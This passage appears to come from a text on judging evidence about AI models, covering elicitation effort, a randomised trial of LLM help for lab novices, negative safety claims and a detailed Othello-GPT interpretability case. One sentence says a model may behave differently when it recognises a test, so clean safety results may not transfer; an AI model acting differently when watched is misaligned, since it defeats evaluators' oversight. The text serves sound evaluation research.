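Fine-tuning on examples of the task is a stronger form of elicitation, but a success is harder to interpret. If a model improves greatly after training on 20 solved problems, it may have learned either the expected format or how to solve the problems. Testing it on a different type of problem that uses the same skill helps to show which. The distinction may not matter to someone assessing a risk if a user could do the same training cheaply, because the model is then dangerous either way.

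Evaluators should report how the score changed as they put in more effort. If the score was still rising when they ran out of time or money, the final figure isn't a good estimate of the most the model can do. A score that stayed at 10% despite a tenfold increase in computing budget and several weeks of work on the prompts is much better evidence of a real limit. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so a low score or a clean safety record may not carry over to ordinary use.

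### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what people can do with a model's help in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people finished the three central tasks.

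Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of finishing by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The ratio of the planned rates is about 2.1, which is inside the confidence interval, so the trial can't exclude the relative improvement it was designed to find.

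The counts provide some evidence about the effect of AI. Using the overall completion rate that best fits the counts under each hypothesis, they are about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds, and about six times as likely as if it triples them. The counts are much stronger evidence about the absolute rate. With 4 successes among 77 people, the 95% interval extends only to about 13%, which excludes both the planned rate of 40.4% and the 27% that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted for the AI group.

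Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) If the model's assumptions hold, the trial rules out an average improvement of more than about 2.6 times, but it doesn't rule out a doubling, no effect, or a modest reduction.

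Some other results favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who doesn't reach an early step can't complete the later ones. Still, summarising the trial as showing that AI didn't help would be a mistake.

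The trial also used novices, who may not have got the best out of the models. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This doesn't rule out a benefit from more skilled use, because the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, and some may have used the models more because they were struggling. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

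The trial's result applies to the models of mid-2025. When the trial began, participants had systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Mistakes in choosing materials and genetic sequences were common in the trial. A newer model that made fewer of them could have a larger effect, and the upper limit of 2.6 does not rule that out.

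### What a negative claim needs

Anyone making a negative claim should state the effect size or failure rate they mean to rule out, and show that the test would probably have detected it. The company might report that it drew its 300 harmful requests at random from those users had sent, and that its graders caught 95% of the harmful answers it had planted among the replies. The evidence would then support the claim that this version of the model gives harmful answers to no more than about 1% of such requests, which is much narrower than the claim that the model is safe.

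A negative claim can be justified without ruling out every other prompt, probe or larger budget that might have succeeded. No finite set of tests could rule them all out, so requiring this would make every negative claim unjustifiable. When a side effect hasn't appeared in a drug's trials, for example, regulators ask for an upper limit on its frequency based on the rule of three, not for proof that it never happens, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

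The critic's reply is stronger when a determined person might misuse the model. Attackers can try thousands of prompts and need only one to work, so an afternoon of testing is weak evidence of what they could achieve. Evaluators should put in at least as much effort as they expect from an attacker and report how much they put in. A critic who still thinks the test was too weak should be able to say what a better one would change. For the biology trial, the change could be adding a third group of novices with several weeks of training in using the models.

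## A full example: does Othello-GPT represent the board?

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Every trapped disc then flips to the player's colour. The list of moves so far therefore determines the board, but working out the board from that list requires keeping track of all the flips.

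*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello to study whether a network that learns to continue sequences also learns to represent whatever produces them. The network, Othello-GPT, was an eight-layer transformer trained on lists of moves, each given only as the name of a square, such as C5. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or the fact that C4 is next to C5. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. Both learned only to predict the next move, with no reward for winning.

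The claim to test is that the version trained on random games computes the state of every square and uses it to predict legal moves. At least five other explanations are possible. The network may have memorised games, or learned statistics about which moves tend to follow others. The activations may contain only a record of the moves, from which the probe computes the board. They may record who placed each disc but not the later flips. Or the network may apply many local rules, each covering a few squares in certain situations, without any general method for tracking the board.

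### Legal moves

Li and colleagues checked whether the move the network rated most likely was legal at every step of games it hadn't seen. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

In some games, a good score on this test would be very weak evidence that a model represents the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) describes a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where a player can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The untrained network's failure shows that legal moves are much harder to make by chance in Othello.

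To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four first moves, from the training data and trained the network again. Its error rate was 0.02%. The four openings are mirror images or rotations of each other, so C5 accounts for a quarter of all possible games. Even if the test included all four openings and every error came from games that began with C5, the error rate on those games would be only about 0.08%. The network can't have memorised the games that were removed, but it could still have learned statistics or local rules that work whatever the opening.

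### The first probes

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table shows the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

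*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe, which is a small neural network, learned to calculate the flips itself. If it could do this from any record of the moves, it should also have done well on the random network, but there it was barely better than the linear probe. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because training might have made the record of moves easier to read.

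The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Editing the board

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different disc there. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers could otherwise use unedited information. If the edited board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal ones were missing.

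Across 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions scored against the same edited boards. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the edited board, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

If the board existed only in the probe's calculations, we wouldn't expect these edits to produce the right moves. General damage to the network wouldn't explain the result either, since each edit had to make particular moves more likely and others less likely. The results on impossible boards also count against explanations based on memorised games or statistics about move sequences, because no sequence leads to those boards.

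The edits might work by activating a pathway that is normally dormant, as the patches in GPT-2 Small might. They also test only how the network gets from a board to its moves. The experimenters supplied the change to the board, so the results don't show how the network computes a board from a list of moves. It could do so with local rules.

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares was right at most 75.0% of the time. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, accuracy on the same network rose to 99.6%.

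A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. To recover a disc's colour from a network that stores ownership, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The earlier truth probe had the same problem with the word "not". The original null result was correct for black and white, but it didn't justify the conclusion that the representation was nonlinear.

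The new result also makes it much less likely that the probe itself calculates the board. Whether a disc flips depends on a combination of other discs, which a linear probe can't work out by adding up separate records of moves. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on a random network was right at most 37% of the time, but this is a poor control, since always guessing "empty" would do better. Li and colleagues' linear probes were right about 73% of the time on a random network, which is a more believable baseline and still far below 99.6%.

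Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board by adding one of the probe's directions to the activations. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Another linear probe detected which discs had just flipped, and subtracting its direction for one of those discs reduced the average from 1.69 to 0.49. A network that recorded only who placed each disc would have no direction for flipped discs.

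### A board without flips

Garg measured how much of the board can be predicted without calculating any flips. The predictors received the move number and, for each square, whether anyone had played there and, if so, who and how many moves ago. These inputs describe the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The predictors gave a floor of 0.80 for black and white labels and 0.81 for "mine" and "theirs". The ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board.

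| Probe | Accuracy | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 0.74 | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 0.89 | 45% |
| Linear, mine or theirs | 0.99 | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white scores below the floor, so its score gives no evidence that the network calculates flips. It also gives barely any evidence about colour, because about 46% of squares in these positions were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random would score about 0.73.

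The nonlinear probe's 45% is probably too low, because Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was 98.3% accurate, which would cover about 90% of the headroom if the same floor applied to their data.

The result for "mine" and "theirs" is strong evidence against a record of placements without flips. It's weaker evidence against local rules, because Garg's predictors didn't approximate the flips. If a set of rough rules could predict 95% of squares, a probe with 98.6% accuracy would make about 72% fewer errors than those rules. Another way to test for a simple record of placements is to change the rules of the game. In *MetaOthello* (2026), the same list of moves leads to different boards under different rules, but a record of who played where would be the same for both boards.

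### One board or many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. If that were always true, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by recording the first layer where their probes got all 64 squares right and the first layer where the network's top-ranked moves were all legal. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network might be able to find legal moves with a shortcut, such as checking what surrounds each empty square.

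Measurement error could explain some of this. A probe that is right about 99.6% of squares gets the whole board right only about 77% of the time if its errors are independent, and these probes became less accurate late in the game. But Nanda and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they required the probes to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that make each move legal. Editing the board also still worked late in the game, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. The network therefore probably has both a representation of the board and some shortcuts.

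Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, accept this mixed picture, although all three worked on the original Othello study. They define a world model as something that a simple function can read from a network's activations. To exclude trivial cases, they add that an equally simple function shouldn't be able to read it from the input or the output. They call a world model causal if it affects some aspect of the output, and causally complete if it fully determines the output. They think Othello-GPT has a world model but also relies on brittle heuristics, so the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

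Others give the heuristics a larger role. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a 2025 paper discussed below, cites an analysis by jylin04 and colleagues (2024) that describes the network's computations as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because hundreds of local rules could together produce an accurate board, and the probes and edits would then work just as well. The difference should appear in unusual games, where some local rules would fail but a general method would still give the right board.

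### Different routes to the same board

In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after sequences that lead to the same board, and different continuations after sequences that lead to different boards. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT on this. The version trained on random games did well, but the version trained on championship games allowed different continuations for most pairs of openings that led to the same board.

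They also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves. The version trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, but the championship version failed immediately. The championship version had done fairly well before this test: 94.8% of its moves were legal, and a nonlinear probe classified 90.6% of squares correctly.

Vafa and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A model trained on shortest routes almost always predicted a legal turn, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time. But the model scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the test of whether it allows the same continuations after different routes to the same place. When they gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell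 to 8%.

A network can therefore produce legal outputs and score well on a probe without having a coherent map. A transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan handled detours much better, as did the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games. Claims about "Othello-GPT" should therefore specify the model's training data.

### New tasks

Someone who says that a network has learned a world model may also expect it to use that model for new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with five kinds of network they had trained to predict Othello moves. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned each network on a small set of labelled games, and examined its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should make the same prediction for two lists of moves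 that lead to the same board, and often make different predictions for different boards.

On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer not trained on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. Learning to predict moves therefore made almost no difference to the first score and lowered the second. In the other four kinds of network, it improved the first score but also lowered the second.

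The networks were especially likely to treat two boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to predict the board itself often predicted a wrong board that still had the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to find legal moves.

This is evidence against the broader claim that learning to predict Othello moves gives a network a board it will use for any task. I don't think it counts for much against the narrower claim about Othello-GPT. A network can use the board to predict moves without using it to learn random labels. A network that stores each square separately would probably give similar answers for boards that differ by one disc, which would lower its score for distinguishing boards. The networks tested were also different from Othello-GPT. The paper reports in one place that about 90% of their leading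 moves were legal and in another that nearly 100% were. If the lower figure is right, they were much worse than Othello-GPT at choosing legal moves.

In Othello-GPT, the linear probe recovers nearly all the squares, including many that don't affect the next move. Its activations therefore contain more than "enough of the board", though the network may use only that much.

### Putting the results together

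| Result | Rivals it excludes or makes unlikely | Rivals left |
|---|---|---|
| Moves stay legal when training omits games that open with C5 | Memorised games | Move statistics, local rules |
| The nonlinear probe is wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 25.4% on a random network | Chance, a probe that can calculate the board from any network | A record of moves that training made easier to read, a board the network doesn't use |
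| Edits produce the right legal moves, even on impossible boards | A board that exists only in the probe, a board the network can't use | Dormant pathways, local rules |
| A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" is 99.6% accurate | A probe that calculates the flips | A board the network doesn't use, local rules that produce the board |
| The same kind of probe recovers 92% of the headroom above Garg's floor | A record of placements without flips | Rules that approximate the flips |
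| Different routes to the same board allow the same continuations | Statistics that depend on the order of the moves | Local rules that are accurate in ordinary games |

These results support each other because most of them would mislead us for different reasons. The nonlinear probe could have calculated the board itself, a problem the linear probe largely avoids. The linear probe could have found information that the network doesn't use, but then the edits should have failed. As with the two detectors for deceptive replies, agreement between results is much stronger evidence if their errors are unrelated.

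The experimenters used the probes to choose the edits, so the two aren't fully independent. But this makes the combination more convincing, because edits based on a probe that had picked up something irrelevant wouldn't have worked.

Repeating the same kind of test on more models adds less. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without supervision, and similar board features across the models. They call this considerably stronger evidence than earlier work. It is stronger evidence that many kinds of network develop a decodable board. But it doesn't help rule out the rival explanation that networks contain a board and don't use it, because we would expect the same result in all seven models if that were true.

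Local rules are the main alternative explanation left in the table because every result there is compatible with some version of them. More probes of the same network wouldn't change that, but comparing its internal board with the real board in unusual games could.

### Wording the verdict

"Othello-GPT has a world model" is a defensible summary under some definitions. *MetaOthello* describes a common one, in which a world model is an internal representation from which someone could reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data. The linear probe is good evidence that Othello-GPT has such a representation. But many readers would take the phrase to mean that the network understands the rules, always uses its board representation or could use it for other tasks. The evidence doesn't establish that the network understands the rules, and it counts against the other two claims.

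The probe result also doesn't show that the network organises its activations around the board. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can score highly even when the property accounts for only a small share of the variation in the activations.

A better verdict is as specific as the earlier claims about refusal, and includes the known exception:

In the version of Othello-GPT trained on random legal games, a linear probe can recover whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours" with over 99% accuracy. This is well above what a record of placed discs would allow. Editing this information changes the predicted moves to fit the new board. Late in the game, however, the network probably also finds legal moves by shortcuts that don't need the whole board.
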